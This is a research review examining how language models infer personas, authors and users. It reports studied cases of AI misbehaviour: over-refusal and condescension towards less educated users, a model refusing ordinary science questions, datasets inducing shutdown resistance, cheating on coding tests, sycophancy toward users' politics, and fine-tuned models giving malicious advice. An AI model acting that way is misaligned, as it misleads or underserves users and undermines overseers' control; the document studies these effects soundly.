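Joshi and colleagues' probes also did better than chance when trained on very early layers. These probes had a different task, predicting whether an upcoming answer would be true, but their success at such early layers is better explained by a response to the question's wording than by a developed representation of who wrote it.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of statement, including science, logic and fiction. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they did little better than chance when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert (about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a general truthfulness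 direction did exist.

However, steering along that general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one subject increased its confidence in correct answers. This is a problem for the persona hypothesis, which requires a general representation that controls what the model writes. A set of narrower personas, each truthful about a few subjects, would fit these results better. Joshi and colleagues suggest something similar because their probe's performance varied by topic.

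Chatbot training may have obscured a simpler representation of truth. Probes for factual, logical and similar truths scored 0.74 at detecting the flattering answers before this training and 0.62 after it. The persona hypothesis is about what models learn from ordinary text, so chatbots are not ideal for testing it.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model might instead treat sources differently while it is learning from them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and facts about famous people. They replaced each person's name with a meaningless alias and labeled each of two sources with a random string of letters.

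In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases, such as one stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on questions with answers. The answers agreed with definitions from the reliable source and contradicted those from the unreliable one. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases from both sources, with no questions to show which were correct. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but statistically clear.

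The model had learned to absorb more from the reliable source than from the unreliable one. When a source's label was right 95% of the time, the label even outweighed the evidence, so the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones.

If real training works like this, a model would absorb less of what unreliable sources claim. Joshi and colleagues propose instead that the model learns both the accurate claim and the myth, and that the persona determines which it writes. Researchers could compare the two accounts by teaching a model conflicting claims from sources of known reliability, then measuring how easily a prompt in the unreliable source's style elicits the false claim. If the model never absorbed that claim, changing the prompt's style should make little difference.

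Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know what causes the effect. They also couldn't explain why the model, when asked directly whom an alias referred to, did even better with definitions from a third source it had never encountered than with those from the reliable one. They used only artificial data, in which every definition was labeled with its source.

Web pages usually reach a model without such labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models judge sources, argues that models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Krestnikov cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found that models favour formal, well-presented text when their training data conflicts. If a model's truthful persona depended on these features, the model would also attribute a well-written hoax to that persona.

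Other pages in the training data could supply the missing labels. Joshi and colleagues mention fact-checking websites, which mark particular claims as false, and articles also discuss newspapers' reputations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested a simple version of this by counting documents that contained both a news source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the models' preferences among sources. This is a weak test, because a newspaper can appear beside that phrase for violating the standards as easily as for upholding them, and the study had to use public collections of text instead of the models' actual training data.

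## What fine-tuning reveals about inferred authors

When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true or false answers, its truthfulness also changed on subjects outside the training data. Later studies found that training a model to write faulty code led it to write that it wanted to harm people. One explanation is that the training text changed what kind of author the model inferred, and that this inference affected everything else it wrote.

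### From a training text to a kind of author

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model treats its replies in a chat as the words of a programmer, and assigns a 99% probability that the programmer is careful and a 1% probability that the programmer is malicious. Asked for ordinary code, a careful programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one reply with a hole raises the probability of a malicious programmer from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for code with a hole, perhaps for a class on computer security, either programmer would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

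Fine-tuning only makes the training replies more probable, without carrying out this calculation. If the model already represents malicious speakers, fine-tuning could raise that probability by making the model's replies more like those speakers' replies, which would also change what the model writes on other subjects.

The author is whoever wrote the training text, the character is the speaker whose lines the model produces, usually a helpful assistant, and the model is the network that produces them. In many of these experiments, the author was another language model that researchers had told to write bad answers. A correct inference about this author would not explain why a model became malicious. The experiments can therefore show what sort of speaker a model infers from a text, but that inference may be wrong about who wrote it.

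### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

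The educational control rules out exposure to insecure code as enough to change the model's behaviour. It also fits the author-inference reading, because supplying faulty code for a lesson doesn't suggest malice. But a model that follows instructions will already write insecure code on request, so it may have had little to learn from these examples, and its behaviour might have stayed the same for that reason alone. A better control would match how much the model learns in each condition.

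Later datasets produced larger effects. Turner and colleagues found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that such rates shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

### Old bird names

Betley and colleagues later trained models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to answer as if they were in the 19th century. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a model stating that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

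Old bird names aren't harmful, so a general tendency towards harmful content can't explain this result. An inference about the writer can explain it, since someone who uses those names probably lived when they were current. But the model may have inferred only the document's date. Old books contain both the old names and the old number of states, so a direct association between them might also be enough to explain the result.

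A useful control, like the educational one, would be to train a model on the same names in text clearly written by a modern historian. If the model takes account of who is writing, it should still answer as if it were in the present.

Data other than bird names can produce the effect, and it occurs in more than one model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find datasets of about 150 examples that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They ran the search on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned five other models on the datasets it found. Of the datasets that induced 19th-century answers in the original model, 85% did so in all five others.

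### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning changes GPT-4o internally. They fine-tuned it on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions that might elicit malicious answers. All the wrong-advice datasets caused misalignment, and the correct-advice datasets did not. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

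To study the activations, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from text like that used in GPT-4o's pretraining. They picked the 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

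The strongest feature, the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models gave no misaligned answers in the test.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned from ordinary text, and the steering results pass the intervention test for representation. But the feature seems to concern speakers within a text, and a feature for a murderer's voice in a novel is not a guess about the novelist. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found something similar in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text related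 to the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. This suggests that a single direction for harmful content wasn't responsible, since steering with it should have increased every kind of bad answer. Several of the ten features involved sarcasm, so some of the fine-tuned models may have been writing parodies of advice. However, Wang and colleagues chose the features for their effect on misalignment, so it isn't surprising that many have unpleasant associations.

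### Reward without training text

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to well-known prompts that tell chatbots to ignore their rules.

The rewarded answers came from o3-mini itself, so there was no outside author to infer. The result is better explained by a change in the model's character than by a guess about who wrote a dataset. It also suggests that the models in the other experiments were unlikely to be only copying traces of malice left by a language model told to give bad answers.

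### Losing earlier safety training

Fine-tuning might instead damage a model's safety training and so release harmful behaviour that was already there. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Before fine-tuning, that version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas.

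Fine-tuning probably does cause some damage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, as the author-inference reading predicts. But even the upvoted answers caused some, although a helpful chemist's answers give little reason to infer a malicious author.

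The effect can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that they had trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four correct examples in each. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with good health advice. This would make sense if the training had switched the model back to a character it already represented. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

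### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a simpler way to measure character traits. Their method starts with a description of a trait, such as "evil", and builds a steering vector, called a persona vector, from responses with and without the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Researchers can also use the vector to monitor the trait.

Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts. Instructions, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning could all shift a model along these vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning, like a prompt, acts as new evidence about a character. But a vector built to detect evil answers should respond to them whatever their cause, so the shared vector shows that the results are similar but doesn't establish that the model reached them in the same way.

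### The persona selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic combine these findings into a general account. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If so, training the model to give a particular reply to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way.

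The idea that models infer an author explains why fine-tuning on insecure code has different effects depending on whether a user asked for the code. It also separates the Assistant's traits from those of the model and of an implied author. For example, in a story about a helpful assistant that later becomes corrupt, the author plans the betrayal, not the assistant. A model that continued the story could produce harmful text without having represented the assistant as malicious at the start.

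One of their own experiments shows why the Assistant may not be the whole explanation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability question for heads or a program for poisoning a city's water for tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave heads and tails about even chances. Since the model was completing the user's message, later training had affected more than the Assistant's lines.

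Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they reject the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities over characters. They suggest that when a chatbot makes a mistake no person would make, the model is failing to simulate a human-like character because it lacks the ability. That explanation may be true, but it makes the account hard to refute, because behaviour unlike any plausible character's doesn't clearly count against it.

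### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 prompts were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures are for groups of up to 20 prompts and use the layer that gave the best result, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker.

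They then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of prompting an ordinary model to be evil. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness on a broader set of prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
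| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Only fine-tuning produced a strong negative correlation in every model. This is good evidence that the models didn't switch completely to a character who is equally evil about everything. They may still have inferred a speaker with narrower faults, since a programmer who sabotages code may be more dangerous on some subjects than others. The last column is a bigger problem for the persona selection account, because eight evil answers are also evidence about a speaker, but they produced a different pattern from fine-tuning.

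Li and colleagues also changed the format of training examples while keeping their content. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into computer functions that returned the same advice. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. The format shouldn't matter so much if the model were mainly inferring a malicious or careless author. A drop would be expected if misalignment spreads by similarity, because the reformatted training data no longer resembles the test questions.

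Their results also suggest that misalignment does not correspond to a single direction. In Olmo, the directions for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. The models could still share some features, such as Wang and colleagues' toxic persona, because each direction combines the effects of many features.

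One dataset in the study consisted of answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and contained no harmful advice. Training on it still caused misalignment, and in a Qwen model the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.80 to the one from bad medical advice. This is hard to explain as the spread of harmful content. It would be easier to explain if the model had inferred that the speaker was contrary, although the two datasets also had similar conversational formats.

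### A solution that is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models become broadly misaligned because a general change is easier to learn than one that applies only to, say, medical questions. Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower change by varying the learning rate during training on risky financial advice. None of their runs learned the training data equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere.

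Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, had more success by restricting which layers could change. They first fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. For each pair of subjects, the results from different models and training settings fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

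The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of questions about home repairs. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, it would give them to 54% of home repair questions.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training only a few layers could change the line's slope, β. From medical advice to home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. A model can therefore learn unsafe medical advice with less effect on other subjects.

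The lines don't settle whether the model infers an author, because either a single variable for an unsafe speaker or simple similarity between subjects could produce them. The ease of learning a general change doesn't settle it either, since that change may be easier to learn because the model already represents unsafe speakers. An experiment would need a case where the easiest solution and the most plausible speaker predict different behaviour.

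### The default character

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a learned habit spreads from one character to others. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four habits, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. They paired each model and habit with each of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

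Habits spread more widely when the system prompt produced activations close to those of the model's default assistant. Greater distance from the default correlated with narrower spread, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Zhao and colleagues then added a step before teaching the model a habit under a "playful" prompt. They trained it to respond to ordinary web text under that prompt as it would by default. Without this step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under the others. The added training eliminated that difference, but for the goblin habit it only reduced the difference from 61.9 points to 51.3.

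These results support the idea that changing a model's default character affects its other characters. But the distance between two prompts' activations could reflect any similarity between the prompts, not just similarity of character. The experiment also does not test whether the model inferred who wrote the goblin examples, because it is about the character the model plays.

### One character or several habits

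If a fine-tuned model takes on a single character, its answers should be consistent with how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and compared the models' answers with their self-descriptions. Some of the models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

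The models' usual self-descriptions don't rule out an inferred speaker, because a malicious character might lie about itself. But if the theory can be made to fit both honest and dishonest villains after the fact, it didn't predict how the models would describe themselves. The simpler explanation is that fine-tuning changed the models' advice without changing some of their usual self-descriptions.

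### Predicting the effect before training

The persona selection account would be more convincing if people could read a dataset, decide what sort of speaker it suggests and predict how a model will change. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the study's datasets by choosing from eight behaviours. In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the dataset did induce. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets induced several of the behaviours.

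GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. One of the less predictable datasets contained ordinary answers to everyday questions, and a model fine-tuned on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so the low human score doesn't show that most training data has such surprising effects. A model may also detect signs of a speaker that people miss, as it can when identifying the author of a text. But some effects are hard to attribute to any inference about a speaker. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on a preference for a particular animal to another model through training data containing only number sequences.

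## How a guess about the user changes the answer

A chatbot can treat two users differently without any fine-tuning in between. It might infer a user's attributes from what they write, and a wrong guess can affect advice that the user acts on.

Researchers test for this by keeping a request fixed and changing only the cues about who is asking. They might ask whether to see a doctor about sudden weight loss, once in standard English and once in a dialect, and compare how often the model answers "yes". The right answer has to be the same for both users, because otherwise a difference could be good advice. Almost any added text can shift a model's answers, so researchers also need to check that the effect depends on what the cue suggests about the user.

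If a prompt states that the user left school early, the model doesn't have to infer it. If that statement changes the answer, the model is using the information and may also be inferring something further, such as what the user believes. Only experiments in which the user never states the attribute can show that a model infers it without being asked.

### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standardized American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. For n pairs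 of tweets, an adjective's score is:

score = (1/n) × sum over all pairs of log [P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version)]

If "lazy" is twice as probable after the dialect version of a tweet, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with speakers of African American English.

The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives GPT-4 most associated with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, its top adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests that training on human feedback improved what the models wrote about Black people but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

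The models also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs, although this relationship was weak and not statistically significant for GPT-3.5. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 35.3% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, it chose the death penalty 10.5% and 6.2% of the time, respectively. These figures include some unpaired tweets, which may differ in topic. For the translated pairs alone, average conviction rates across models were 67.6% and 59.1%, so topic can't explain the whole difference.

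Hofmann and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 and two other older models, RoBERTa and T5, were reacting to any dialect or to any departure from standard English. Compared with African American English, Appalachian English produced the same stereotypes about half as strongly, and text with random errors also produced them less. Indian English did not produce them to a significant degree. The researchers didn't run these tests on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

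In these prompts, the user quotes a speaker and asks the model to judge that person, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot forms a view of its own user unprompted. The models also may not have inferred the speaker's race. The web contains mocking imitations of the dialect, and a model could learn from them to associate the dialect's grammar directly with insults.

### Real conversations before a fixed question

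Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a user's own writing changes a model's answers. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their age, sex and ethnicity. To the end of each conversation, they added the same questions, such as whether to seek medical help for a symptom or what starting salary to ask for. They then compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to different groups.

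Llama 3's answers to Black and White users differed significantly on a little under half of the 102 medical questions. Chance alone would produce such differences on about 5% of questions. However, the team had selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so a small influence could easily show up. The average differences in salary were small, with the largest just over $400. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible for government benefits, though eligibility didn't depend on sex. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

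When asked about politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more common, the models gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and more conservative ones to Black users than to White users. A model that guessed users' politics from how Black Americans usually vote would have given Black users more liberal answers. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the models may have responded to something else in their conversations.

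The conversations differed in topic as well as style, with some about the user's values or a controversial subject. Kearney and colleagues note that some users may have stated their identity outright. The study shows that a model's answer can depend on who wrote the earlier messages, but it doesn't separate the effect of style from the effects of topic or stated facts.

### Wording or a guess about the user

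In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) expanded the medical, legal and salary questions from that study into 14.8 million prompts. They signalled the user's race with a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

If the models inferred a user's race and adjusted their answers to it, different cues for the same race should have similar effects. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the correlation between different types of cue for the same group averaged only 0.66. Adding a name, for example, affected the answers in much the same way whichever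 group the name suggested.

The direction of the bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, one cue produced significantly higher outcomes for Black users and another produced significantly lower ones. A researcher who used only names could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who used only dialect.

In separate queries, the researchers asked the models to identify the user's race as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

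| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| First name (range across three lists) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | about 0% |

OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, but dialect changed its answers more than those of the other models. This is the best evidence that wording can affect an answer without the model guessing the user's race. It isn't conclusive, because a model can hold information in its activations that it doesn't state when asked, as in the dashboard study.

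A simple measure of reading difficulty, based on sentence length and word complexity, also helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. A model may give shorter or more cautious answers to simply worded questions regardless of who asks them.

Other results are more consistent with the model acting on a guess about the user. In seven of the nine combinations, the race that a model assigned to the user helped predict its answer and had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to suggest. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the assigned race was associated with a difference of $1,239, compared with a non-significant $238 for the intended race. But GPT-5.2 assigned the race in a separate query, so some feature of the prompt could have influenced both answers independently. Its medical and legal advice also showed no such association.

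Tonneau and colleagues conclude that these effects are responses to particular signals in the text. That seems right for the overall pattern, but guesses about race could still affect some answers. Researchers could isolate the effect of those guesses by changing the model's internal representation of the user's race without changing the prompt's wording.

### Users described as less educated

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, the 2024 version of Claude Opus, and Llama 3 8B on the TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. One biography describes Alexei, who is from a small Russian village, had little schooling and likes fishing. Another describes a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate.

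All three models did worse on TruthfulQA when the user was less educated or not a native English speaker. But Alexei's biography states his lack of schooling and is written in broken English, so either could have caused the drop. In a further test, the researchers kept the language and hobbies in each pair of biographies nearly identical and changed only the user's education. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly, with refusals counted as incorrect.

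| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude scored about 25 points lower for a less educated Iranian user than for a more educated one, but only about two points lower for a less educated American. GPT-4's scores barely changed, so its lower scores in the main experiment may have come from the exaggerated language or other details of the biographies used there. Llama did much worse with any biography, and it did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Because any biography can lower a model's score, comparing one biography with no biography isn't enough to show the effect of what the biography says.

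Some of Claude's errors were refusals to share information it gave to others. Across both sets of questions in the main experiment, it refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. Asked which bombs release an especially large share of their energy as heat, it normally answered "nuclear", but it declined to tell a less educated Russian user and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them.

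The paper suggests that training on human ratings may contribute to the problem, because raters who don't know a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, but it doesn't test this explanation. The models are more than two years old, and the differences between them suggest that the problem isn't inevitable.

### Stated politics

Models also adjust their answers to users' politics. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. They asked for commentaries of up to 200 words and had three models, two of them among the 13, score each one's politics from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

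In one condition, the prompt included a profile of the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", but no opinion on the issue. In another, the user argued for one side without revealing an identity. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted the score from its no-cue level, then subtracted the average shift for left-wing cues from the average shift for right-wing cues.

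The profile alone moved all 13 models towards the politics it suggested. The gap was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. The pattern was nearly reversed for stated opinions, with a gap of 10.3 points for Llama and −5.2 for Kimi, which tended to argue against the user. Across the models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore make Kimi look unlikely to flatter users.

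When a user with a conservative profile expressed a left-leaning opinion, the answers from Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost seven points to the right on average. The exact figure is uncertain because the models that scored the answers agreed less with one another when both a profile and an opinion were present. But the shift suggests that a group stereotype can outweigh what a user has just said.

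This experiment gave the models explicit cues, so it doesn't show that they can detect someone's politics from their style. The prompt also told each model that it was writing for the user in the profile, which it could reasonably treat as a request to tailor the commentary. The models did still have to infer the user's position on a particular policy from a general political type.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used a more natural design. The study generated explanations of ten political topics with and without each participant's own chat history, and participants rated how closely each explanation matched their views. Participants can judge this better than a model given only their political label, but they may also state their politics directly in their chats.

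### Memory and unrequested personalisation

Many chatbots now store notes about their users. The model receives these notes as stated facts, even if another program inferred them from an earlier conversation, so it can treat a doubtful guess as fact in the next chat.

Models often use notes about the user that have no bearing on the question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an answer about GDP that began by mentioning that the user was a retired police officer. Other answers added advice about mental health or careers to a correct explanation. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user who wants audio to fall asleep to may get fast tracks because of a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm.

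Excessive personalisation comes partly from the software that selects notes about the user. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests for this problem, found that memory systems retrieved many notes even for unrelated questions, and that models gave those notes too much weight. Memory also made the models' language more flattering.

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the notes by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, their best version reduced the use of notes from unrelated areas by 8.8% on average, without making the answers less useful. The small improvement suggests that better-organized notes alone won't solve the problem.

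Instructions can also encourage a model to tailor its answers to the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares an ordinary prompt, which tells the model to use relevant memories, with an aggressive one, which tells it to look for connections to the user's life even in factual questions. Under the aggressive prompt, a model that finds no connection should still match the user's usual tone and level of detail.

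### Adapting the explanation or the facts

Matching an answer's level of detail to the user can be useful. A pharmacist and a ten-year-old who ask why antibiotics don't cure colds need different explanations, but both should learn that viruses cause colds. A model can often choose a suitable level from the wording of the question, without guessing the person's age or education. If the level is wrong, the user can ask for more detail or a simpler version.

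An answer that leaves something out is harder to correct, because a user who never hears about a benefit, or who gets only one side of a policy debate, may not realise that another user would have received more. In the experiment on political profiles, the share of commentaries that omitted one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% without a cue to 20% with a profile and 28% with a stated opinion.

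Some adaptations are helpful only if the guess is right. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that Llama offered "budget-friendly" options to users of low socioeconomic status, which could suit someone who has mentioned being short of money but would be presumptuous if based on their grammar. Llama also replied partly or entirely in Spanish to users who wrote in English but said they were Hispanic. OLMo often mentioned books about Black people, as well as health risks more common among them, even to users who had said they belonged to a different racial group.

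## Does this amount to tracking a person?

When a chatbot changes its advice because of how someone writes, it is tempting to conclude that it has formed a picture of that person. The argument for this conclusion has six premises, and the evidence for the early ones is much better than for the later ones:

1. What people write depends on their attributes.
2. Inferring those attributes helps to predict what they write next.
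3. Trained language models infer them.
4. The models represent the inferred attributes and use them in ordinary prediction.
5. The models bind the attributes into one model of a writer, instead of holding separate correlates.
6. That model includes the writer's beliefs and aims.

The first four could all be true of a system that does not track a person. It could store one number for age and another for nationality, and use both, without linking them to the same person.

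Few people would deny the first premise, which requires only that a writer's attributes make some difference to the text on average. That difference can be small. A tenancy agreement reads much the same whoever drafts it, and the same person writes differently to a landlord and to a sister. Inferring the writer therefore helps a model predict a diary more than a contract.

### Predicting without inferring the writer

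The theory of Xie and colleagues supports the second premise. In it, each training document has a single hidden "concept" that determines which words tend to follow which. Short biographies, for example, usually go from a name to a nationality. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred this pattern will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Evidence for a concept builds up quickly. If each example is twice as probable under the right concept as under a wrong one, ten examples favour the right one by about 1,000 to 1.

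Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. The networks' predictions improved with more examples in the prompt and with longer ones. This improvement disappeared when all the training documents came from one concept, or when the prompt used a concept missing from the training data. If the hidden quantity is a type of writer, a model may likewise infer only the types it has learned. But the theory doesn't require the concept to have anything to do with a writer, and in the biography example it is a kind of document.

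A network may also predict well without inferring the hidden quantity. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) trained networks to answer a question from a set of worked examples. Some networks had to compress the examples into a short summary before processing the question, while ordinary networks could compare the question directly with each example. The summaries often captured the hidden quantity, but the networks that used them predicted no better than the ordinary ones. Similarly, a language model might predict a diary's next sentence from similar earlier sentences, without estimating anything about the diarist.

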